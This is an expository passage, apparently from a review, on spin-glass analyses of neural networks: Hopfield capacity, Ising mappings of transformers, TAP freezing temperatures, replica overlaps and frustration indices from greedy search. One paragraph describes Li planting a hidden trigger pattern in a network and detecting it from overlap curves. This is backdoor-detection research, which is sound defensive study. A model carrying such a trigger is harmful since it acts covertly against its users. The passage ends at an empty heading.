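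Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1985), in *Storing Infinite Numbers of Patterns in a Spin-Glass Model of Neural Networks*, used the replica method to find where recall breaks down. As long as the ratio of patterns to neurons, p/N, is below about 0.138, every pattern has a stable state close to it. At the limit, this state differs from the pattern in about 1.5% of the neurons. Above the limit there is no such state, so the quality of recall drops suddenly. A network of 1,000 neurons can therefore hold about 138 patterns. Other researchers had derived a much stricter limit, N/(2 ln N), or about 72 patterns for the same network. The two results are consistent because the stricter limit applies to recall without a single wrong neuron.

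The calculation also shows that a memory need not be a ground state. Below p/N = 0.051, the states near the patterns have the lowest energy. Between 0.051 and 0.138, spin-glass states that resemble none of the patterns have lower energy, but energy barriers proportional to N keep the memories stable.

Amit and colleagues derived the figure of 0.138 by assuming replica symmetry, although they knew it fails at zero temperature. They expected the correction to be small. *Techniques of replica symmetry breaking and the storage problem* collects later estimates, which range from 0.138 to about 0.155.

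Temperature is useful in this network too. *Spin-glass models of neural networks* (1985), an earlier paper on a fixed number of patterns in a very large network, finds two ground states per pattern, the pattern and its mirror image. Below 0.46 times the critical temperature, other stable states appear that mix several patterns. A moderate temperature removes these mixtures but keeps the memories.

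Even here, as Sherrington notes, the couplings differ from those in a magnet, because they have to put the energy valleys in the right places and make them wide enough to include noisy starting states.

### What the analogy loses in a feedforward network

A Hopfield network settles into a local minimum of its energy, and that minimum is its answer. The energy explains the computation.

The state that a feedforward network computes is generally not even a local minimum of the spin energy, and the network has no mechanism for reaching one. Each neuron responds only to the layer before it, while the corresponding spin also interacts with the layer after it. For example, suppose neurons can take only the values +1 and −1, and the pull on one spin is +0.5 from the previous layer and −2 from the next. The network sets the neuron to +1 because it uses only the first pull. The total pull on the spin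 is −1.5, so flipping it to −1 would lower the energy by 3.

This removes most of what made the analogy useful for memory. A ground state of the spin energy is not an output of the network. High barriers between minima don't slow the network down, since it never has to cross them. Nothing in its operation corresponds to temperature, and the basic energy formula has no term for an input. Hohm calls modern networks "only loosely connected" to Hopfield's.

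The spin energy can still be used to measure the weights. It depends on how their signs and sizes combine around loops, which a histogram of weight values cannot show. Researchers who use this reading have compared trained networks with random ones to try to find out whether the energy is related to how well a network performs.

### Transformers as Ising models

In *Ising models of deep neural networks*, Stosic, Stosic and Stosic (2022) converted eleven pretrained transformers into spin systems. Transformers are the architecture behind current language models and some image classifiers. Each transformer layer supplies four weight matrices, stacked one after another, and each matrix couples one set of spins to the next. BERT-base, a language model with 12 layers, becomes a system of 65,280 spins and about 71 million couplings.

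They wanted the density of states, g(E), which is the number of spin arrangements with energy E. Because 65,280 spins have too many arrangements to count directly, they estimated g(E) with the Wang-Landau algorithm. The algorithm sets g(E) to 1 at every energy, then proposes random spin flips. It accepts a flip from energy E_1 to energy E_2 with probability g(E_1)/g(E_2), or with certainty if this ratio is above 1. After each step, it multiplies the estimate at the current energy by a factor f. Energies visited too often therefore acquire high estimates, which makes further visits less likely. Once the algorithm visits all energies about equally often, the estimates are roughly proportional to the true counts. It then refines them by repeating the process with a smaller f.

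Stosic and colleagues shuffled each network's weights by swapping every weight with another from anywhere in the network, which keeps the values but destroys their arrangement. The trained BERT-base had energies spanning 2.74 units per spin, against 0.90 after shuffling, and its lowest energy was −2.01 per spin, against −0.52. Shuffling leaves the total coupling strength unchanged, so a deeper true minimum would mean a smaller frustration index, the quantity that Wendin and colleagues estimated for convolutional networks. The comparison doesn't show which aspect of the arrangement matters, because the shuffle both scrambles the signs and moves large weights between layers.

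They then built spin systems from only some of a network's layers. With few layers, the trained and shuffled versions had nearly the same width. The difference grew as they added layers and levelled off once they had included about half the network. They concluded that the structure spans many layers and that analysing one weight matrix at a time would miss it.

Not every network fits the pattern. GPT-2 medium reached a lower energy after shuffling (−0.52) than before (−0.33), although its range was slightly wider before. BLOOM-350m had a minimum of −0.10 before and after shuffling, with range widths of 0.22 and 0.19. DeiT-base, an image classifier, had widths of 0.44 and 0.43. The paper's appendix describes DeiT-base's trained range as narrower than its shuffled one, which contradicts these figures, and suggests that the simulation may have converged poorly.

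#### Does the width track performance?

Stosic and colleagues proposed grading a network by its density of states, without test data. To check this, they shuffled only a fraction of the weights and measured how much worse the network became. For GPT-2 they used perplexity, which is lower when a language model predicts text better, and for ViT-base, an image classifier, they used accuracy on ImageNet photographs. The percentage changes below use their measures.

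| Share of weights shuffled | GPT-2: width per spin | GPT-2: change in perplexity (Wikitext-2) | ViT-base: width per spin | ViT-base: change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.96 | 0 | 8.84 | 0 |
| 1% | 6.07 | 0.03 | 7.88 | 0.02 |
| 5% | 4.50 | 0.3 | 5.73 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 3.40 | 3.1 | 4.01 | 0.1 |
| 20% | 3.00 | 30.7 | 2.04 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 2.96 | 9,808 | 1.90 | 15 |
| 100% | 3.00 | not given | 1.89 | 79 |

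They read these results as a sign that the width is more sensitive to damage than the task error is. That is true for light damage, but it makes the width a poor measure of accuracy. With 20% of its weights shuffled, ViT-base had lost almost no accuracy, yet its width had already fallen most of the way to the fully shuffled value. Between 20% and 100%, its accuracy collapsed while its width stayed at about 2, so the width alone cannot distinguish a nearly intact classifier from a useless one.

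The test also compares damaged copies of one network, which is easier than comparing different networks. The width per spin is 3.02 for OPT-125m but 0.27 for OPT-1.3b, a model from the same family that is about ten times as large. The data also seem to contain a copying mistake, since the errors listed for OPT-125m and GPT-2 on another text collection, Lambada, are identical at every level of shuffling.

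They also used the density of states to calculate the specific heat, which measures how strongly the energy fluctuates at a given temperature, and took the temperature at which it peaks as the critical temperature. For OPT-125m this was 0.109 with trained weights and 0.031 with shuffled ones, in arbitrary units. Shuffling also lowered the critical temperature of most of the other networks, but BLOOM's stayed at 0.034 and GPT-2 medium's rose from 0.036 to 0.083.

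#### What the mapping leaves out

The conversion ignores biases and normalisation steps. It also ignores residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. These shape much of what a transformer computes.

Attention lets a transformer combine information from different words, using separate query, key and value matrices. The queries and keys together determine which words influence which, and the values contain the information that is passed on. Stosic and colleagues add the three matrices together because all three eventually feed the same set of spins. A positive query weight can then cancel a negative key weight, although the network never adds the two. The spin system therefore models some of the transformer's weights, but loses part of the information in them when the matrices are added.

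### A symmetry check on the published energies

The gauge transformation provides a simple test of these numbers, which Stosic and colleagues do not report having made. In their spin system, every coupling joins two adjacent layers. Take any arrangement of the spins and flip all the spins in every second layer. Each coupling now has exactly one flipped spin at its ends, so every term in the energy changes sign, and an arrangement with energy E becomes one with energy −E. (In the language of gauge transformations, flipping these spins together with their couplings reverses the sign of every coupling in the network, so the couplings J and −J have the same set of energies.)

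The density of states must therefore be symmetric about zero, with the highest energy as far above zero as the lowest is below it. This holds for any weights, trained or shuffled, but it depends on the layered structure. The frustrated triangle lacks this symmetry, with energies of −1 and +3, because three mutually coupled spins can't form alternating layers. Residual connections would also break the symmetry, since each one skips two weight matrices and would join spins that are either both flipped or both unflipped.

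The published values are inconsistent with the symmetry, which requires the width to be twice the depth of the minimum. ViT-base has a minimum of −2.33 per spin, so its width should be 4.66, but the reported width is 8.84. Subtracting the depth of the minimum from the reported width gives the highest energy the simulation reached, which is 6.51 for ViT-base. Doubling whichever extreme is larger in magnitude gives the smallest width the symmetry permits, which is 13.02.

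| Trained network | Reported minimum | Reported width | Implied maximum | Smallest possible width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-base | −2.33 | 8.84 | 6.51 | 13.02 |
| GPT-2 | −1.79 | 6.96 | 5.17 | 10.34 |
| GPT-2 medium | −0.33 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 1.18 |
| BERT-base | −2.01 | 2.74 | 0.73 | 4.02 |
| OPT-125m | −2.35 | 3.02 | 0.67 | 4.70 |
| OPT-1.3b | −0.23 | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.46 |

Rounding can't account for gaps of this size. If the simulation found an arrangement of ViT-base's spins with an energy of +6.51, flipping every second layer would produce one at −6.51, almost three times as deep as the reported minimum. For BERT-base, the simulation instead missed most of the positive energies. Either the random walk left large parts of the range unexplored, or the program calculated something other than the published formula.

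Poor exploration is the more likely explanation. Low-energy arrangements are extremely rare, and according to the appendix, a random walk has great difficulty reaching them in systems of this size. The authors stopped refining at a threshold of 10⁻⁴ instead of the typical 10⁻⁸ because going further did not improve convergence. The paper argues that an unconverged density of states can still distinguish good networks from bad ones, but part of the difference between two networks may then come from how easily a random walk explores them.

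The check does support the direction of the main result. For each network, the larger of the two extremes gives the deepest energy the simulation is known to have reached. By this measure, the trained weights reach lower energies than the shuffled ones in ten of the eleven networks, and DeiT-base is a tie. The trained weights go deeper even in GPT-2 medium, at −0.59 against −0.52 for the shuffled ones. But these values are only bounds, and the true minimum of the shuffled networks could lie well below the values the walk found, so the ratio of 2.74 to 0.90 for BERT-base shouldn't be taken as a measure of how much order training created.

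### From spin glass to hidden order

In *Neural Networks as Spin Models*, Barney, Winer and Galitski (2024) tracked throughout training the temperature at which the spins first freeze. This avoided the search for low energies.

Their starting point is a network with random initial weights. The weights feeding a layer are independent Gaussian numbers with variance C divided by the number of neurons in the previous layer, where C is a constant of order 1. As a spin system, this is a Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model in which spins interact only with the adjacent layers. Using the replica method, Barney and colleagues calculated when the disordered high-temperature state becomes unstable. For a network of L + 1 layers of equal size, this happens at

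T_c = √(2C cos(π/(L + 2))).

With C = 1, T_c is 1 for two layers and 1.32 for five, and it approaches 1.41 for a very deep network. The rise makes sense because a spin in the middle of the network has random couplings to two neighbouring layers, while a spin at either end has them to only one. Below T_c, the network is expected to be a glass with broken replica symmetry, as in the original model.

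The replica method averages over random weights, so it no longer applies once training has shaped them. For trained networks, Barney and colleagues used the Thouless-Anderson-Palmer (TAP) equations, which describe one given set of couplings. The unknowns are the thermal averages m_i of the spins, and with β = 1/T the equations are

tanh⁻¹(m_i) = β Σ J_ij m_j − β² Σ J_ij² (1 − m_j²) m_i

where both sums run over j. The first sum is the average pull of the other spins. The second is a correction. Spin i influences its neighbours, which then pull back on it, and this echo of its own state should not count as an outside influence.

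At high temperature the only solution is m_i = 0 for every spin, so no spin is frozen. Near the transition the m_i are small and the equations can be linearized, so T_c is the temperature at which the smallest eigenvalue of a certain matrix first reaches zero.

In the ordinary Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model, the largest eigenvalue of the coupling matrix J is 2, the squared couplings of each spin add up to 1, and the smallest eigenvalue of the TAP matrix is 1 − 2β + β², or (1 − β)². This eigenvalue touches zero at T = 1, where many other eigenvalues are also close to zero. This is typical of a glass, in which a huge number of solutions appear at once. If training adds one strong collective direction that raises the largest eigenvalue of J to 3 and leaves the rest unchanged, the smallest eigenvalue of the TAP matrix becomes 1 − 3β + β², which reaches zero at a temperature of about 2.6, well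 before the others. The spins then freeze into a single arrangement or its mirror image.

Barney and colleagues observed this kind of change in networks with three hidden layers of 512 neurons, trained on the MNIST digits. Some networks used ReLU neurons, and others used neurons that could output only +1 or −1, to stay closer to the spin picture. At the higher of two learning rates, the final error rates were 1.9% for ReLU and 2.7% for the two-valued neurons.

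Both types behaved similarly. Early in training, a few eigenvalues separated from the rest and the glassy transition disappeared. After an irregular start, T_c grew as a power of training time, then slowed to a smaller exponent at around the time the error rate stopped improving. With a learning rate 100 times lower, T_c stayed roughly constant for several epochs (passes through the training data) before it began to rise, and the gap between the smallest eigenvalues opened at about that point. Nearly all of the growth in T_c came from the largest eigenvalue of the coupling matrix. The part of the equations that depends on squared couplings changed by no more than 1.2%.

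They call the new low-temperature state a "hidden order" because the frozen arrangement has no visible pattern, as in a Mattis model. The results are good evidence that training replaces the initial glass with a more orderly state, at least near T_c. The agreement between the two types of neuron suggests that the effect doesn't depend on the activation function.

The meaning of the order is much less clear. Barney and colleagues speculate that it encodes the classification task, but they did not compare the frozen arrangement with the network's activity on actual digits. A Hopfield network that had stored ten digits would have ten pairs of memory states, but here one pair dominates. More pairs may appear at lower temperatures, where the linear equations no longer hold. The spin glass could also return at those temperatures, so the result doesn't show what the low-energy landscape of a trained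 network looks like.

### Overlaps between thermal samples

Li (2025), in *A Spin Glass Characterization of Neural Networks*, samples the spin arrangements directly. Li builds a Hopfield-type "twin" of one feedforward network, with the same neurons and weights but connections that act in both directions. A simulation then produces 1,000 replicas of the twin at each temperature in a range. The average absolute overlap between pairs of replicas, plotted against temperature, gives a curve that characterises the original network.

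Most of the experiments used small networks that learned to distinguish the digits 0 and 1. The twin contained only the three middle layers, each with 256 neurons, for a total of 768 spins. Two unrelated arrangements of 768 spins have an absolute overlap of about 0.03 by chance. Li updated a whole layer at a time. This is exactly equivalent to updating the layer's spins one by one, because they have no couplings to each other, although Li treated it as an approximation.

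Trained networks had higher overlaps than random ones at low temperature, and the difference was detectable from about T = 2.5 downwards. Repeating the simulation on one network barely changed its curve. Ten networks trained on the same task varied more, but remained distinct from random networks. Li found the same separation in networks that classified colour photographs and networks that generated Shakespeare-like text.

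The curve also showed a change that training loss and test accuracy missed. After 792 training steps, one network had a training loss of about 0.00015 and a test accuracy above 99.9%. After 3,168 steps both figures were the same, but the overlaps had risen considerably. It is hard to say what this extra information is useful for, since the additional training didn't improve performance on this simple task. Wrong labels in the training data also increased the overlaps at higher temperatures, so a high overlap can accompany memorised errors as well as successful learning.

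Li attributes the high overlaps of trained networks to the appearance of many metastable states and links them to replica symmetry breaking. An average overlap can't establish this. In Parisi's solution of the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model, as Sherrington gives it, the average overlap below the glass temperature T_g is 1 − T/T_g, leaving mirror images aside. This reaches 1 at zero temperature, but so does the overlap of a plain ferromagnet, which has no replica symmetry breaking. High overlaps in trained networks fit Barney and colleagues' single hidden order at least as well. A histogram of the overlaps would help to decide between the two, since a single hidden order would produce two sharp peaks and replica symmetry breaking would produce a spread. Li's 1,000 replicas contain the data for this histogram, but Li reports only the average and lists this among the limitations.

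The input format also affects the curve. When Li gave the networks 32 numbers per image instead of 10, most of those trained on three or more digits had lower overlaps, closer to those of random networks. A low overlap therefore doesn't mean a network has learned little.

In the most practical experiment, Li looked for hidden vulnerabilities. Before normal training, Li taught a network to give a fixed response to one random input pattern, then rescaled its weights so that their distribution looked like ordinary random initialisation. The overlap curve still revealed the planted pattern. Li then trained the network normally at two learning rates. Both versions reached similar accuracy, but their overlap curves differed, and the version trained at the lower rate remained easier to disrupt with the planted pattern. The method worked when Li inserted the pattern into the features the network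 received from an earlier image-processing stage. It failed when Li put a visible pattern into the colour photographs themselves, possibly because the earlier stage had transformed it beyond recognition.

### One trained network instead of an ensemble

Spin-glass theory mostly describes averages over random couplings, while a trained network has a single set of couplings that are far from random, so one can object that the theory doesn't apply. For example, the Hopfield model's storage limit of about 0.138 patterns per neuron holds for random patterns, and nothing guarantees a similar limit for the structured weights of an image classifier.

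Physicists average over the random couplings to learn what a typical sample does, as Sherrington explains. A trained network is not a random draw from any known distribution of couplings, so there is no typical sample for it to resemble. The objection is therefore correct about results that rely on this average, such as the formula for T_c, so Barney and colleagues use that formula only for untrained networks.

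Spin-glass methods still apply to trained weights, however. Once the couplings are given, whether by a random number generator or by training, every arrangement has a well-defined energy and a well-defined probability at each temperature. A piece of spin glass in a laboratory is also a single sample. Monte Carlo simulation, the family of random-sampling methods that includes Li's procedure and the Wang-Landau algorithm, works on one given system, and so do the TAP equations. When Barney and colleagues tested the TAP equations on a single untrained network, the transition appeared at the temperature that the average over random weights predicts.

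A Monte Carlo simulation on trained weights gives correct results if it runs long enough to explore the important arrangements, but the failed symmetry check shows that a simulation can fall short of this. The correction term in the TAP equations stops at second order in the couplings. The higher-order terms are negligible in a large system with independent random couplings, but training makes the weights depend on one another, so these terms could matter in a trained network.

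Li appeals to self-averaging to justify using one network instead of an average over many. This is the weakest form of the reply, because self-averaging is a property of random ensembles, and the distribution of overlaps is not self-averaging when replica symmetry breaks. Li doesn't need the argument, because the curves are meant to describe individual networks. The ten networks trained on the same task are better support, because they show directly how much the curve varies between training runs. Each network is compared only with its own replicas, so neurons don't have to be matched between separately trained networks.

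The words "phase" and "transition" are harder to apply to a trained network. Hohm shows that a finite system has no true phase transition, because its energy and related quantities change smoothly with temperature. A bucket of water freezes sharply enough for practical purposes, and physicists can define the transition precisely by considering ever larger amounts of water. For a trained network, it isn't obvious what a larger version of the same system would be. Widening the layers, adding more of them and enlarging the training set might each lead to a different limit. The T_c that Barney and colleagues calculate for a trained network is best understood as a property of its weight matrices, determined mainly by their largest collective eigenvalue. It can be interpreted as a freezing temperature to the extent that the network behaves like a large system.

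## Measuring the frustration of a trained network by repeated greedy search

The random walk that Stosic and colleagues used to find low energies probably left large parts of the energy range unexplored. Wendin and colleagues chose a simpler search for their October 2025 study of image classifiers. Their algorithm only takes steps that lower the spin energy, and they restart it from somewhere else when it gets stuck. They estimated the frustration index of seven trained networks this way and found that each was less frustrated than randomised versions of itself. They concluded that trained networks contain less disorder than chance would produce, then tested whether this makes the networks' outputs more predictable.

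The study is still a preprint. Linköping University's staff page *Joel Wendin* lists no later version of it. The page does list two other works from 2026: Wendin's licentiate thesis, *A Graph-Based Perspective on Neural Networks*, and a survey of deep linear networks by Wendin and Altafini.

### From a convolutional network to a graph

All seven networks are convolutional and learned to classify ImageNet photographs. A convolutional layer applies the same small grid of weights, its kernel, at every position in an image, so that a given pattern produces the same response wherever it appears. To write such a layer as an ordinary weight matrix, one has to unroll it. Take a kernel with two weights, a and b, that slides along four inputs. The three outputs, before any bias, are

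a x_1 + b x_2, a x_2 + b x_3 and a x_3 + b x_4.

The layer has two parameters, but its graph has six couplings, because a and b each appear three times.

In the full graph, every input value, neuron and output is a node, and every nonzero weight is a coupling. The adjacency matrix A holds the weights, with A_ij as the weight from node j to node i. Wendin and colleagues treat the other parts of the network as follows:

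- Fully connected layers need no unrolling, because each weight already belongs to a single pair of neurons.
- Pooling layers shrink an image by replacing each small window of neurons with its average or its largest value. In the graph, a coupling of 0.01/p joins the pooled neuron to each neuron in a p × p window.
- Residual connections, which Stosic and colleagues left out, become extra blocks of weights between layers that are not adjacent.
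- Biases, ReLU and normalisation layers add no couplings. Normalisation rescales a neuron's input by a positive factor, so ignoring it doesn't affect the sign of any coupling, though it can affect their relative strengths.

Averaging over a 3 × 3 window multiplies each input by 1/9, or about 0.11, but the graph uses a pooling coupling of about 0.003. Wendin and colleagues chose the smaller value for convenience, to match the typical size of a trained weight. This prevents the pooling layers from dominating the total, but the pooling couplings no longer measure how strongly one neuron affects another.

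The resulting graphs are very large. The AlexNet and GoogLeNet architectures each appear twice because Wendin and colleagues took one version from MATLAB and another, with different weights, from PyTorch.

| Network | Nodes (millions) | Couplings (billions) | Parameters (millions) | Couplings per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShuffleNet | 3.91 | 0.28 | 1.4 | 201 |
| SqueezeNet | 3.27 | 0.38 | 1.2 | 306 |
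| ResNet18 | 3.01 | 2.80 | 11.7 | 239 |
| AlexNet (MATLAB) | 0.94 | 0.67 | 61.0 | 11 |
| AlexNet (PyTorch) | 0.73 | 0.66 | 61.1 | 11 |
| GoogLeNet (MATLAB) | 4.80 | 1.52 | 7.0 | 217 |
| GoogLeNet (PyTorch) | 4.80 | 1.45 | 6.6 | 218 |

Unrolling turns each kernel weight into many couplings, so a kernel weight affects the result much more than a weight in a fully connected layer, which produces only one. Most of AlexNet's 61 million parameters are in its fully connected layers, but these layers supply less than a tenth of its 670 million couplings. The convolutions supply nearly all the rest.

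### The frustration index as a minimum

Let S be the matrix with the spins s_1, …, s_n on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The matrix SAS then has entries s_i A_ij s_j, which are the network's weights after a gauge transformation. Wendin and colleagues score each spin arrangement s by

e(s) = Σ(|A| − SAS) / (2Σ|A|)

where both sums run over all entries of the matrix. A satisfied coupling adds |A_ij| − |A_ij| = 0 to the numerator, and an unsatisfied one adds 2|A_ij|. So e(s) is the share of the total coupling strength that the arrangement leaves unsatisfied. The frustration index ε is the smallest value of e(s) over all 2^n arrangements. In terms of the spin-glass energy, E = −(1 − 2e)Σ|A|, so the arrangements that reach ε are the ground states.

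ε can't be higher than 0.5, although Wendin and colleagues give its range as 0 to 1. If each spin is set by a fair coin toss, each coupling has an even chance of being unsatisfied, so the average of e(s) over all arrangements is exactly 0.5. ε is the minimum of e(s), so it can't exceed that average.

How close a disordered network's ε comes to 0.5 depends on how many connections its neurons have. The frustrated triangle has an ε of only 1/3, even though its only loop is frustrated. In a large network, the pulls on a neuron with d couplings of random sign mostly cancel, leaving a net pull of about √d times a typical weight. The total strength of those couplings is about d times a typical weight, so aligning the spin with the net pull satisfies only slightly more than half of the strength, with an excess of order 1/√d. A random network with few connections per neuron can therefore have a noticeably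 lower ε than one with thousands, and a value of ε means little without a baseline that has the same connections.

### Why the exact minimum is out of reach

Testing whether a network is perfectly balanced is easy. We walk through the graph, giving each neuron the sign that satisfies its coupling to the one before, and check that no two couplings require opposite signs for the same neuron. This takes time proportional to the size of the graph, as Scali and Kyriienko (2026) note in *Learning structural balance of graphs from quantum spectral features*.

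Finding the distance from balance is much harder. It is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for every case would also give fast methods for many other problems that seem to have none. Francisco Barahona proved in 1982 that finding a ground state is NP-hard for spin glasses on three-dimensional lattices.

A reduction from MAX-CUT gives a simple proof for general graphs. MAX-CUT is the problem of dividing the nodes of a graph into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. If every link is a coupling of −1 and the sign of each spin determines its node's group, a coupling is satisfied exactly when its link runs between the groups, so a ground state is a best possible division. Aref, Mason and Wilson (2016), in *An Exact Method for Computing the Frustration Index in Signed Networks*, use this to show that MAX-CUT is a special case of computing the frustration index.

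However, the MAX-CUT argument doesn't apply to a plain stack of layers, because if all the weights are negative, flipping every second layer satisfies them all. The difficulty in a layered network comes from mixed signs, which make even a single layer hard.

Minimizing the frustration of one fully connected layer with weights of ±1 is equivalent to a puzzle called the Gale-Berlekamp game. The game uses a square grid of light bulbs, some of them on, with a switch for each row and each column that reverses every bulb in that line. The aim is to leave as few bulbs on as possible. Each bulb represents a weight, which is −1 when the bulb is on and +1 when it is off. The columns are input neurons, the rows are output neurons, and pressing a switch flips that neuron's spin. *Geometric Variants of the Gale–Berlekamp Switching Game* (2024) credits Roth and Viswanathan with proving that the game is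 NP-hard.

An approximate answer would be enough for most purposes. For this game, *Linear Time Approximation Schemes for the Gale-Berlekamp Game and Related Minimization Problems* (2008), by Karpinski and Schudy, gives a randomised method that comes within any chosen percentage of the minimum, in time proportional to the number of bulbs. But the method requires a full grid, and a convolutional layer's matrix is mostly zeros. For general graphs, Aref and colleagues report that guaranteeing an answer within any fixed factor of the true index is NP-hard if the Unique Games Conjecture, a widely used but unproved assumption, is true.

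Exact calculation is practical for much smaller graphs. Aref and colleagues used integer optimisation software to solve real networks with over 15,000 links in less than a minute. ShuffleNet, the smallest of the seven neural networks by number of couplings, has almost 20,000 times as many links. Scali and Kyriienko instead trained a model to predict the index from statistics of a graph's energies over all spin arrangements. Its average error was less than 0.4 of a sign flip on graphs of 12 nodes. Estimating such statistics for a convolutional network by sampling random arrangements would take little compute, but nobody has exact answers at that size for training the model or checking its predictions.

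That leaves searching for good arrangements. Every arrangement gives an upper bound on ε, because the minimum can't be higher than any arrangement's value. A search can't give a lower bound, so a high value may mean either that the network is highly frustrated or that the search missed a better arrangement.

### The greedy algorithm on five neurons

The algorithm uses the row sum of each neuron, the total of all its couplings after the current gauge transformation. Satisfied couplings count as positive in this total and unsatisfied ones as negative. Each run proceeds as follows:

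1. Choose a starting arrangement and calculate every row sum.
2. Flip the neuron with the most negative row sum, then update the row sums.
3. Repeat step 2 until no row sum is negative.

Flipping a neuron swaps its satisfied and unsatisfied couplings, so the unsatisfied strength changes by the neuron's row sum. For example, flipping a neuron with a row sum of −8 removes 8 units. Each step flips a neuron with a negative row sum and so lowers e(s), which means the algorithm never returns to an earlier arrangement and must eventually stop at a local minimum. The remaining negative entries of SAS then show where in the network the unsatisfied couplings are.

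A network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output is small enough to work through by hand. Its weights are:

| | h1 | h2 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 4 | −2 |
| x2 | −2 | −6 |
| y | 1 | 4 |

The total strength is 4 + 2 + 2 + 6 + 1 + 4 = 19. One search starts with all five spins at +1, and another starts with x1, x2, h1 and y at −1 and h2 at +1. Each search needs one flip.

| Row sum | First search: start | First search: after flipping x2 | Second search: start | Second search: after flipping y |
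|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| x2 | −8 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| h1 | 3 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| h2 | −4 | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| y | 5 | 5 | −3 | 3 |
| Unsatisfied strength | 10 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| e(s) | 0.526 | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.158 |

In the first search, both x2 and h2 have negative row sums. The algorithm flips x2, which has the lower sum. The flip satisfies both of x2's couplings and makes the row sum of h2 positive. Only the coupling between x1 and h2 remains unsatisfied, so e(s) is 2/19, or 0.105.

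No arrangement can bring ε below 2/19. The loop x1–h1–x2–h2 has three negative weights, so at least one of its four couplings must stay unsatisfied, and the weakest of the four has strength 2.

The second search stops at 3/19, or 0.158, with the couplings x2–h1 and h1–y unsatisfied. The two final arrangements agree on x2, h2 and y and differ on x1 and h1, so their overlap is (3 − 2)/5 = 0.2. To get from the poorer minimum to the better one, the search would have to flip both x1 and h1. Flipping h1 first raises the unsatisfied strength from 3 to 4, and flipping x1 then lowers it to 2. Flipping x1 first raises it from 3 to 9. The algorithm never accepts an increase, so it can't make either first flip.

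The order of the flips also matters. If the first search had flipped h2 instead of x2, only y would then have had a negative row sum, and flipping it would have led to the mirror image of the poorer minimum.

The greedy choice was the right one in this case, but in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model a more cautious rule finds lower energies. *Quenches in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model* (2024) compares greedy descent with "reluctant" descent, which flips the spin that lowers the energy the least. In simulations of up to 40,000 spins, the final energy of reluctant descent was consistent with reaching the ground-state energy in the limit of a very large system, but reluctant descent takes far more steps. *Energy-Decreasing Dynamics in Mean-Field Spin Models* reports that it finds lower energies than greedy descent from the same number of starting points, but that greedy descent does better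 in the same computing time because it can make more attempts. The paper suggests a mixture in which about one step in ten is greedy.

Many quick greedy runs are a reasonable choice for graphs with billions of couplings. But a trained network isn't a Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model, and nobody has shown how far above a trained network's ground state greedy descent stops, so the published values of ε could be too high by an unknown amount.

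### Eighty restarts

Restarting reduces the risk of ending in a poor minimum. The five-neuron network has 32 possible starting arrangements. The greedy algorithm reaches the true minimum from 20 of them and the poorer one from the other 12, so a single random start fails 37.5% of the time. Two random starts both fail 14% of the time, and ten almost never all fail. This calculation isn't possible for a network with millions of neurons, because the number of poor minima is unknown.

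Wendin and colleagues ran the algorithm 80 times on each trained network, making a million random single-neuron flips before each run. They described the runs as 80 replicas of one spin glass and took the lowest of the 80 results as their estimate of ε. All 80 results were close together, which they interpreted as a sign that the landscape is not very rugged near its ground states.

A million flips is not enough to randomise the largest networks completely. If the program picks neurons with replacement, about 17% of GoogLeNet's 4.8 million neurons end up at −1, and two such starting arrangements still have an overlap of about 0.43. In the PyTorch version of AlexNet, which has 0.73 million neurons, about 47% end up at −1 and the starting arrangements are almost unrelated. The 80 runs therefore start from a narrower range of arrangements in GoogLeNet than in AlexNet.

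### Three kinds of randomised network

To judge whether a trained network's frustration is unusual, Wendin and colleagues needed to know how much to expect without training. *Structural balance in complex networks* (2026), a review of research on signed networks, lists well-founded null models among the concrete benefits of the link with spin glasses. Wendin and colleagues used three null models, each removing different features of the trained network but leaving the pooling weights unchanged.

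| Null model | What it changes | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| N1 | shuffles the parameters within each layer | the connections, each layer's parameter values and the repeated kernels |
| N2 | shuffles individual couplings across all convolutional and fully connected layers | the connections and the overall collection of weight values |
| N3 | draws new random weights, as if training had not begun | the connections and the repeated kernels |

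In N1, all copies of a kernel weight change together, which preserves the convolutions. In N2, each copy moves separately. This destroys the convolutions and, like the shuffle Stosic and colleagues used, moves large weights between layers. For N3, Wendin and colleagues initialized the weights with two standard methods, Xavier (with a uniform distribution) and He (with a normal distribution). They made 80 networks of each kind and ran the algorithm twice on each.

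The trained networks had an ε of about 0.4, compared with roughly 0.5 for N3. In all seven cases, the trained network was less frustrated than N1, and N1 was less frustrated than N2. For most networks, N2 was slightly less frustrated than N3. The gaps between the trained networks, N1 and N2 were small, but a t-test on the means gave p-values below 10⁻⁵⁰.

An ε of 0.4 means that the best arrangement found satisfies 60% of the coupling strength, whereas a random arrangement would satisfy 50% on average. Wendin and colleagues call this "rather far from structural balance". The trained networks are about a fifth of the way from the maximum ε of 0.5 to perfect balance at 0.

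The 80 values for a trained network come from 80 searches of the same weights, so their spread reflects the randomness of the search and not the variation between separately trained networks. The tiny p-values therefore show only that the search reliably gives different values for these particular networks and their shuffled versions. The same ordering appeared in all seven networks, which is better evidence of a general pattern, although the seven include two versions of AlexNet and two of GoogLeNet. Running more searches on the trained networks doesn't bias the comparison, because the test used the average result and not the lowest.

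A more serious difficulty is that all of these values are upper bounds. The search found arrangements that reach 0.4 for the trained networks, so their true ε can only be that low or lower. The value of 0.5 for N3 would not by itself show that its true ε is high, because even a useless search returns about 0.5. However, the cancellation argument implies that a random network with many connections per neuron does have an ε close to 0.5. This argument ignores the repetition of weights in a convolution, but it makes the gap between trained and untrained networks credible.

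It doesn't carry over directly to N1 and N2, which reuse the trained values. The claim that a trained network is less frustrated than the same network with shuffled weights therefore depends on the greedy algorithm falling short by similar amounts in both. A slower search, such as reluctant descent, on a few networks of each kind would be a useful check.

The comparison with N1 is the strictest of the three because it holds the values within each layer fixed, so only their arrangement can account for the difference. The difference between N1 and N2 is harder to interpret. Wendin and colleagues suggest that convolutional structure reduces frustration, but they say they don't know why it should, especially as N3 has the same structure and stays near 0.5. N2 also moves weights between layers, so comparing it with N1 can't isolate the effect of the convolutions.

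### The part of the network that an image switches on

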